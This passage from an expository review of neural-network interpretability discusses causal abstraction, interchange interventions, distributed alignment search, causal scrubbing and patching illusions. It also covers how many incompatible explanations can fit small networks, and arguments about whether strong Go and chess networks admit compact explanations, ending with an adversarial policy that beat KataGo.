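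To test the rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They set the units that matched the first pattern to zero, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the second. The results were worse for the 12 squares around the centre. On the other squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the first pattern and 0.8% with the second. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the units respond to specific patterns. But the average fall in probability was only twice as large with the first pattern (0.062 compared with 0.031), and in most cases the network still predicted the move. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

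They also replaced the rule-like units in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still chose legal moves with high accuracy, whereas replacing the same units with their average activations sharply reduced its accuracy. This replacement shows that the rules preserve most of what the rest of the network uses from those units, while ablation can show only that a unit matters.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a mapping from one model's activations to another's. The models' representations were very similar once aligned, and Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier work. They are right that probes can pick up misleading correlations, and similarity across models makes it less likely that the board is a quirk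 of one network. But they did not intervene on the activations, and several networks could all encode a board that none of them uses. The earlier experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a network uses the board.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The Othello edits each tested one variable. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it would mean for a whole algorithm to describe a network correctly. It starts with an alignment, which assigns a set of activations to each variable in the algorithm and provides a function τ that translates their values into values of the variable. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. A is an abstraction of N under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some aligned activations I to values i,

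τ(N with I set to i, run on x) = A with τ(I) set to τ(i), run on τ(x)

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose our hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of activations carries S. We can test this with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching:

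1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations that supposedly carry S. According to the algorithm, S is now 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is 12, the result fits the hypothesis. It also fits two others, as this table of predicted outputs shows:

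| What the replaced activations carry | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + c | 12 | 7 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 14 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Only the second source can show which two numbers the network added, because each number in the first is exactly 3 larger than in the base input. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, including some for which rival hypotheses make different predictions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this at successive layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model trained here to add three numbers. It compares the hypotheses that the network has added nothing yet, has added two of the numbers, or has added all three, with a separate hypothesis for each possible pair of numbers.

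Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The score needs a baseline, because some pairs can match even if the swapped activations don't play the role the explanation describes. When the source and base inputs are the same, a match shows only that the network and the algorithm give the same answer without an intervention. In a task with two equally common answers, swapping activations that have no influence on the output might still produce matches about half the time.

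### Finding a variable that no unit carries

We usually don't know which activations carry S, and there may be no group of units that carries it separately from everything else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can make a correct hypothesis fail. Their example is a tiny network with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, which should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

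h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is always right, since the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Suppose we think that h₁ carries p. To test this, we run the network on p = 0, q = 1, but replace h₁ with its value from p = 1, q = 1. The output should be "true", because the algorithm would now treat both inputs as 1. But h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". If we instead rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true". The first test failed because p is spread across h₁ and h₂, even though the hypothesis was right about the algorithm.

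Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. Researchers fix the network's weights and the algorithm, choose a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, and start with an arbitrary rotation. They run many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates, measure how much the network's outputs differ from the algorithm's predictions, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce that difference.

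Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm has one variable for each pair, indicating whether its objects match. The best learned rotation achieved an accuracy of 1.00 for both variables, while a search through groups of individual units reached only 0.60, where chance is 0.50. The researchers measured these accuracies on the same data they used to learn the rotation, so new inputs would be a better test.

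A search this flexible may also find structure that training did not put there. The researchers applied it to networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The search couldn't raise the interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it then had many more random directions to choose from. Comparing a result with one from the same search on an untrained network, or with one for an implausible algorithm, helps show how much of the score comes from the search.

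### Causal scrubbing

An interchange on S tests the explanation's account of S, but not whether the explanation omits anything else that matters. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In a single run, it replaces every activation that should be safe to replace if the explanation is correct.

Suppose the explanation of the adding network is that one group of activations carries a + b, another carries c, and the rest don't matter. For the input (1, 2, 3), we replace the first group with its activations on a random input with the same a + b, such as (2, 1, 7). We replace the second with its activations on an input with the same c, such as (9, 4, 3), and the rest with their activations on an unrelated input, such as (8, 8, 5). If the explanation is right, the output is still 6.

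Now suppose that half of c's contribution goes through the second group and half through a unit that the explanation omits. The interchange on S still gives 12, because the omitted unit keeps its normal value. Scrubbing gives the omitted unit its value from (8, 8, 5), so that unit contributes 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the output is 7. Researchers average such errors over many inputs and report how much of the network's original performance remains.

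Scrubbing does not penalise an explanation for including too much. If we claim that every activation depends on the exact input, we can never replace an activation with a different one, so the explanation passes perfectly. Scrubbing also mainly checks that performance survives replacements, whereas an interchange checks that the output changes to a particular new value, so it is useful to do both.

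### How ablation and patching can mislead

Ablation and patching can both put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. As the population vector example showed, a large effect may then come from the unusual value rather than the unit's importance. Researchers reduce this problem by using activations from real inputs. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, builds this into its definition of an alignment for interchange tests, under which a network state has a meaning in the algorithm only if some input produces it. However, an activation from one input may still combine with activations from another in a way that no input would produce. A good check is to test whether the conclusion holds across several replacement values and sources.

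Backup pathways can create the opposite problem. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two activations, and both always carry the same signal. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Real networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often contributed more and partly made up for the missing contribution. Similarly, when Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer used information from before the edit and restored the original disc.

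They dealt with this by repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last. Hazineh and colleagues' edits to single middle layers also worked, which eases the worry that so many edits simply force the answer. Researchers can also ablate suspected backups together, or hold later parts of the network at their original values so that they can't compensate. Holding them fixed measures a component's direct effect, while letting them change measures its effect on the network as a whole. The two can differ greatly, so a report should make clear which it gives.

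Patching a direction in activation space can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023, and a two-unit example shows how it arises. One unit's activation, x, is 1 if the rook can mate and −1 if it can't, but no later part of the network uses it. The other's activation, y, affects the move score but is always zero on real inputs. The network uses a third signal, r, which is also 1 or −1 depending on whether the rook can mate, and the score is r + 2y.

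For example, (x, y) might be (−1, 0) in a base position without the mate and (1, 0) in a source position with it. Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the base's component along the diagonal to match the source's and leaves the perpendicular component alone, which gives (0, 1). The score rises from −1 to 1 because the patch uses the difference in x to activate y, which normally plays no part. The score would rise by the same amount if the network did read the mate from the diagonal direction.

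If we replace both units completely, we get (1, 0) and the score stays at −1, which exposes the problem. Patching x and y separately also exposes it, because neither patch has any effect. Another sign is that y never equals 1 on a real input. Distributed alignment search is especially likely to find such directions because it looks for whatever makes the output match. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in 2024 that some good explanations also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. This is a reason to treat the warning signs as a prompt for further tests, not as proof that an explanation is wrong.

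### Whether an adequate explanation has to pass

If an explanation says that a network uses a variable to choose its moves, it implies that changing the variable would change the moves in certain ways. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) goes further and holds that having a causal structure means that such counterfactual statements are true. On this view, which is close to Woodward's, an explanation of the network's internal causes is inadequate if the counterfactuals it implies are false.

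An explanation can fail one experiment and still be correct. The 20-degree network fails the test if we look for p in a single unit, even though it computes what the hypothesis describes. An edit may also fail because a later layer undoes its effect or a backup component compensates for it. To reject the explanation, we need to rule out these possibilities, which is difficult because nobody can try every alignment. But the explanation becomes less informative each time its defender responds to a failure by proposing a more complicated alignment. Someone who claims that a network uses a variable should be able to say roughly where the variable is and what would count as evidence against the claim.

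An explanation can be adequate without a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and suggest that the right measure depends on the situation, since safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input. An explanation that correctly predicts 90% of interventions may be enough to describe how a network usually plays, but it would not be enough to guarantee that the network never makes a particular blunder.

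In principle, we could also establish the counterfactuals without running the experiments. The weights of the 20-degree network are enough to prove how it responds to every interchange. For a network with 100 million weights, interventions are usually the only practical way to find out.

### Whether passing is enough

Passing interchange tests does not make an explanation adequate, partly because some explanations pass without explaining much. An algorithm with one variable for every activation passes every test because it restates the network's entire computation. A table that lists the output for every input also passes, because it describes no intermediate steps to test. Even among explanations that avoid both extremes, incompatible algorithms can sometimes pass the same tests.

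A variable can also pass the test when it misdescribes what the network computes at that point. Suppose the activations we identified with S in the adding network hold a and b separately, and a later layer adds them. Inserting the activations from (4, 5, 6) would still give 12. Geiger and colleagues found this problem in BERT, a Google language model. They gave it pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and it had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second. An alignment with a variable for whether one word implied the other had an accuracy of 1.00. But the researchers could split that variable into two parts that carried the identities of the words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the activations apparently held the two words and not the relation between them.

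The same check gave a different result for the network that compared pairs of objects. Attempts to extract the first object's identity from the variable for "these two match" scored 0.51, about chance. This network seems to have computed the relation and discarded the objects. Trying to split a variable this way is therefore a useful addition to the standard test.

A good score also applies only to the inputs and outputs that the researchers tested. Interventions on Othello-GPT's board give the right legal moves even late in the game, but they do not reveal the other methods that the network seems to use there. The main version of the network also only has to tell legal moves from illegal ones. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 140,000 championship games, then altered one square at a time in each version to see how this affected its preferred move. The squares that mattered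 in the main version were almost always those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the championship version. Knowing that the championship version uses the board would explain how it avoids illegal moves, but not why it prefers one legal move to another.

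## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Two explanations of how a network works can be incompatible and still pass every test researchers have set. Statisticians face a similar problem. If y = (a + b)x, measurements of x and y can show that a + b is 5, but not whether a is 2 or 3. A statistical model is identifiable if the data determine each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. The explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if exactly one candidate is valid under a fixed set of standards.

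Explanations can differ without conflicting. A summary of a chess network's strategy and a list of the attention heads that carry it out may both be true, because they leave out different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but describe different computations. Identifiability can fail in three ways:

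- Different parts of the network can each reproduce its outputs.
- Different algorithms can each match the network.
- The same algorithm can match the network with its variables in different subspaces of the activations.

Two separate networks can do the same task differently without any failure of identifiability. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that learned to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The harder question is whether full access to a single network is enough to determine its mechanism.

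### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search very thoroughly. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is 1. They tested two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use:

- "Where-then-what" starts with a location. Researchers look for a circuit that gives the right outputs when they remove the rest of the network, and then interpret its parts.
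- "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm. Researchers propose one, and then look for activations that behave like its variables in interchange interventions.

An even simpler network shows how several circuits can pass the first kind of test. It has inputs p and q and four hidden units, which replace negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, p + q)

h₂ = max(0, p + q − 1)

h₃ = max(0, p − q)

h₄ = max(0, q − p)

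The network outputs "true" if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only h₁ and h₂, the score is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This circuit seems to compute "at least one, but not both". If we keep only h₃ and h₄, we get the same scores, but the circuit seems to compute "p without q, or q without p". Both circuits are right on every input, but each leaves out half of what the network does.

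We can expose the omission with an interchange intervention. Suppose we run the network on p = 1, q = 0, but replace h₁ with its value from p = 0, q = 0. According to the first explanation, "at least one" is now false, so the output should be "false". But h₃ still contributes 1, and the output stays "true".

Interpreting a circuit introduces further choices. h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2, so we could read it as "at least one" by setting a threshold between 0 and 1, or as "both" by setting it between 1 and 2. The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these readings, as it does here, or leave both open.

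Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Interchange interventions did not single out an explanation either. The researchers listed 56 algorithms that build XOR from simpler logical operations and tested two of them. Both had alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

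These counts probably overstate how many explanations really conflict. If one unit encodes "at least one" and a unit in the next layer copies it, an algorithm may pass with its variable assigned to either unit. Both alignments would then be correct, though Méloux and colleagues' definition treats them as incompatible. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. The result that two different algorithms both fit perfectly is harder to dismiss.

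XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there is little data to distinguish between explanations. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four functions. A chess network has to do much more with its units, which may rule out many candidate explanations, but it also has far more places to find them.

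Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger ones. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), defensible changes to the analysis also led to different circuits, but these were not interchangeable, so the choice of analysis mattered. The problem may be worse for some answers than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of units were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

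### How a flexible alignment can fit almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations before assigning them to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. A complicated function can perform part of the computation itself.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits that show how this can happen. Both perform the earlier task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The first computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the results. The second computes whether the first pair matches (D₁) and also the final answer (D₂), then copies D₂ to the output. The paper shows that we can translate the values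 in one circuit into those in the other, because B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal.

Suppose a network works like the second circuit, so changing D₁ has no effect on its output. We can still translate D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂, replace B₂ with its value from another input, and translate back. The output will then change exactly as the first circuit predicts. The interchange accuracy is perfect because our translation compares B₁ with B₂ to calculate D₂, which the network only copies.

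Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. For any network and any algorithm, there is an alignment that passes every interchange test, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and chess positions are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
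4. The network's units can be divided up to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations contain enough information to recover the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can calculate any variable the algorithm needs. Under the third, the translation back can always map to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

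The pattern network from the knight puzzle could therefore be mistaken for a look-ahead network on positions where the two algorithms choose the same moves. The translation would recover the position from the activations and then itself compute whether the rook can mate on h4.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. The fifth limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes.

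The theorem shows that suitable alignments exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They first trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both matches fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the variables for those matches were. But with a flexible non-linear alignment, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most flexible alignment reached over 80%. One algorithm, which only copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% under every alignment. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear alignment.

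They found a more striking result in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Each model read about one person giving or saying something to another and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but the non-linear alignments achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The researchers also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained versions of two smaller models that had failed to learn the task. These cases violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

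Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, even a rock might count as computing. David Chalmers replied that the system must have parts whose causal relations match those between the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues develop this reply using causal abstraction, but we still have to decide which mappings to allow.

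### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

Researchers have also reached incompatible explanations without looking for them. In one case, they studied small networks that receive two permutations of five items, out of the 120 possible orderings, and identify the result of applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that such a network represents each permutation as a matrix. It multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer, so that the correct answer gets the highest score. In the network they studied most closely, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only those patterns reduced the loss, a measure of the network's errors, by 70%. The researchers also reported extracting the product matrices from the hidden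 activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on the same task but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the "matrices" are the numbers 1 and −1. They argue instead that most units test for facts about the result, such as whether the combined permutation moves the item in position 1 to position 5.

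A unit can rule out one possibility for the combined permutation by adding two numbers. For example, the combined permutation moves an item from position 1 to position 5 if the first permutation moves it to some position j and the second moves it from j to 5. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it moves the item in position 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position it moves to position 5. If each position is assigned opposite numbers in the two permutations, the sum is zero exactly when the two positions are the same. A nonzero sum therefore rules out a move from position 1 to position 5, and enough units of this kind can identify the whole permutation.

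These units replace negative sums with zero, so each misses some mismatches that another unit has to detect. Using the sum's absolute value instead should let one unit detect all of them. When Stander and colleagues made this change, accuracy remained perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They also showed that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the new account. For example, the more of these facts two permutations share, the higher their matrix score tends to be.

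In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both groups had described individual units correctly but had not fully explained how the units combine to produce the answer. Both had missed that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For instance, one common type of four-dimensional matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors, and the network has at least one unit for each of their 25 ordered pairs. Units built this way must have the properties each group observed.

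The new account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned this type of matrix much more often than another of the same dimension. This type requires at least 25 units, while the other requires at least 100. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the dispute to motivate their explanatory virtues (Jaburi worked on both papers). The new account does well on one of these virtues because it connects facts that the earlier accounts left separate.

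To test the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. They applied these to 100 trained networks. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, while Stander and colleagues' guaranteed nothing for any of them. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the minimum their program calculates may be lower than the explanation could support. Their own explanation guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. They found that many of these did not have the structure it describes in their weights, so the dispute is settled for only some of the networks.

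They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the earlier account could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was not strong evidence for it.

### Ways to choose, and what they cost

One option is to allow only simple alignments, such as linear maps. A linear map cannot compare D₁ with D₂, because no weighted sum can do that. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the linear alignment's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything. But restricting alignments to linear maps assumes something about how the network stores information, which is part of what we are trying to discover. We may miss a variable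 that the network stores non-linearly. Several candidates may also remain, since Méloux and colleagues found many perfect alignments using groups of individual units, without any rotation.

Linear maps can also produce false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", but the model never uses it. Another is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and determines the verb. A sentence about one man gives (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman gives (2, −1). If we replace the first sentence's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the second's, we get (0, 1), and the verb changes to "are", so the model seems to choose the verb by gender.

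This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, but it is harder to detect because the model normally uses the activation that changes the verb, and the activation's new value is also normal. *Parasite Features* reports finding such features in real language models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

We could also require an alignment to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues think questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that their alignments for the task with two people had low accuracy on sentences with new names. New sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem, so it matters how the test inputs differ from the original ones. For a chess network, we might find an alignment for "the rook can mate"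 using mates on h4, then test it on mates elsewhere.

Deciding which new inputs make a fair test is difficult. A correct explanation may fail on inputs where the network uses another method, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game. For XOR, there are no new inputs to try.

Preferring the shorter explanation helps more if we count the length of the translation as well as the algorithm. A translation that works out whether the rook can mate would then make the explanation much longer. But there is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never resolved the same question for probes. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. The shorter explanation can also be wrong.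 In the XOR network with four hidden units, either two-unit circuit gives a shorter explanation than the full network, but leaves out part of what affects the output.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a framework, based on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers explain a network at several levels and test the explanations against several criteria. This approach worked fairly well for the permutation networks. Wu and colleagues examined what individual units do, how they combine and what accuracy this guarantees, which revealed gaps that the earlier interventions had missed. But the approach takes a lot of work, and about half of those very small networks still had no accuracy guarantee. Different criteria can also give conflicting results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting units to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led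 to completely different conclusions about the same units.

Finally, we could accept several explanations and judge each by how useful it is for a particular purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every input and intervention, we could not choose between them by experiment, and it may not matter which we use.

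The choice between incompatible explanations matters more when they agree only on the tests already run. An engineer can use a parasite feature to change a verb from "is" to "are", but anyone who uses that feature to predict what the model normally writes about women will be wrong.

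## How complete and how compact an explanation must be

An adequate explanation of a chess network's strategy must be easier to understand than a full list of its weights and more complete than "it tends to attack the king," which leaves out almost everything. Researchers disagree about where between these two it should fall, and some doubt that any explanation of a strong network could be short enough to understand.

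### The argument that a strong Go network has no short explanation

Lillicrap and Kording are among the doubters. Their case for studying how networks learn, instead of how they work once trained, has roughly five steps:

1. To understand a system, we need a compact description of it.
2. Some tasks have compact solutions. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable.
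3. Go has no known compact strategy. After any small number of rules, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better.
4. A network that plays Go well reflects this complexity, so we should not expect a compact description of the network either.
5. The learning rule, architecture and objective do have compact descriptions, so we should explain those.

They present the first step as a summary of experience so far, and accept that somebody may find an "intermediate language" that describes trained networks compactly. A useful one would let us write a strong Go program without training a network.

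Lillicrap and Kording illustrate Go's complexity by estimating that there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, based on 800 moves with 100 options each. But a good strategy can be short even when the number of possible games is huge. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large heaps there are astronomically many games, yet one rule is enough to play perfectly: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the first heap to 1 (001). So although nobody has found a short strategy for Go, the number of possible games doesn't prove that none exists.

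In one sense, Go has a compact strategy. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could ever finish running it. Lillicrap and Kording avoid this problem by asking for a compact way to evaluate a position "instantaneously", which requires a description to be usable as well as short.

The reasoning behind the fourth step does not apply to every network. Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to compress because most of their information comes from a complicated world. No general principle implies, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. This is a good reason to expect long explanations of networks that recognise images, but it does not apply to AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself. Everything in its network follows from the rules of Go,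 the training program and the random numbers used during training, so in principle a few pages of code and a list of random seeds would reproduce every weight.

That would be a very compact description of the trained network, but it would not help us explain why the network selects one move over another. Compactness is therefore not sufficient for understanding. The learning rule in the fifth step has the same problem.

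A simple game doesn't guarantee a simple network, either. A network trained on tic-tac-toe might choose between two equally safe moves for reasons that the three rules don't cover. Attempts to compress networks directly provide better evidence for Lillicrap and Kording's view. When they wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the results.

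### Chess endgame tables

Chess already has a strategy that is complete, perfectly accurate and far too long to read. An endgame table lists every position with up to a certain number of pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. A program builds it backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
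3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

The program is short, but the tables for seven pieces take up many terabytes. Some of the wins they contain take hundreds of moves, and even grandmasters struggle to see a plan in them.

In an online discussion about understanding Go programs, one participant asked what it would mean to understand an endgame table fully, beyond understanding the program that generated it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that tables are a fairly easy case if we accept an explanation that is gigantic but readable in every part. Each entry means something like "White wins this position".

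Lillicrap and Kording's first step therefore needs a qualification. Even if no short summary of the whole table exists, we can give a clear reason for any single choice the table gives by pointing to the positions it leads to. We still lack a general strategy that could replace the table. An explanation of a network could likewise have thousands of readable parts, only a few of which matter for any one move.

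Endgame tables also show when explaining how a system was produced is enough to explain the system itself. Each step of the program that builds a table has a fixed meaning, so a reader who understands the program can tell what every entry means and why it is correct. Training doesn't give a network's weights that kind of fixed meaning, so an account of training doesn't explain them in the same way.

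### Knowing everything a Go program knows

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed nearly the opposite of Lillicrap and Kording's advice. He challenged people to know literally everything about Go that the best Go program knows. At the time, the best publicly available program was KataGo, which combines a network with search. The challenge applies to whichever program is currently the best, so the explanation has to keep up with progress. Filan gave two tests of success:

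- We should be able to predict how the program would respond to new counter-strategies without running it. One example is mimic Go, in which the opponent copies the program's moves.
- We should be able to write a new program that plays just like the original without copying all of its numbers.

The second test has a loophole, because anybody could rerun KataGo's training code to get a new network without copying any numbers from the original or learning anything. One participant in the discussion suggested prohibiting both the new program and its author from doing any training. This is much the same standard that Lillicrap and Kording set for an intermediate language.

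Other participants doubted that anyone could succeed. One argued that much of a Go program's knowledge might consist of something like a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. The weights would be whatever numbers best predict the winner, and there is no reason to expect them to have a shorter description. This may well be true, and it would make the second test very hard to pass, but not necessarily the first. If we knew the 20,000 features, we could often work out which of them a new counter-strategy would affect.

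Another objection was that human ability is too limited, since anyone who could predict every move in their head would play at least as well as the program. Filan replied that people could use a computer, as long as they had written the code themselves. He would also accept an inexact description of the program's responses if it captured all the relevant details. Others suggested a system that could answer any question about the program's play, since nobody could hold all the answers in mind.

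The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned what "know" means here. An athlete's instincts are hard to turn into statements, and a Go network's knowledge may be similar. Filan thought that statements such as "it's a good idea to do x in case y" could cover instincts. Ngo answered that this amounts to reviving an older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote such rules by hand. Filan agreed that the challenge needed a better definition, and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years. Ngo's objection is a serious problem for the word "everything", because we can't check that a list of knowledge is complete without first deciding what counts as an item. It is less of a problem for the two tests, which are about what we can predict and build.

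### A counter-strategy that beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a counter-strategy of the kind that the first test is about. An opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo lures it into forming a group of stones that loops around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search made ten million visits per move. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

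KataGo's results against strong opponents had given no reason to expect that an attack a person can learn would beat it. The explanation "It judges positions better than any human" accounts for those results, but it would have led us to predict that such an attack would fail. The researchers found the weakness by training an opponent to look for one, not by deducing it from an explanation of KataGo's network.

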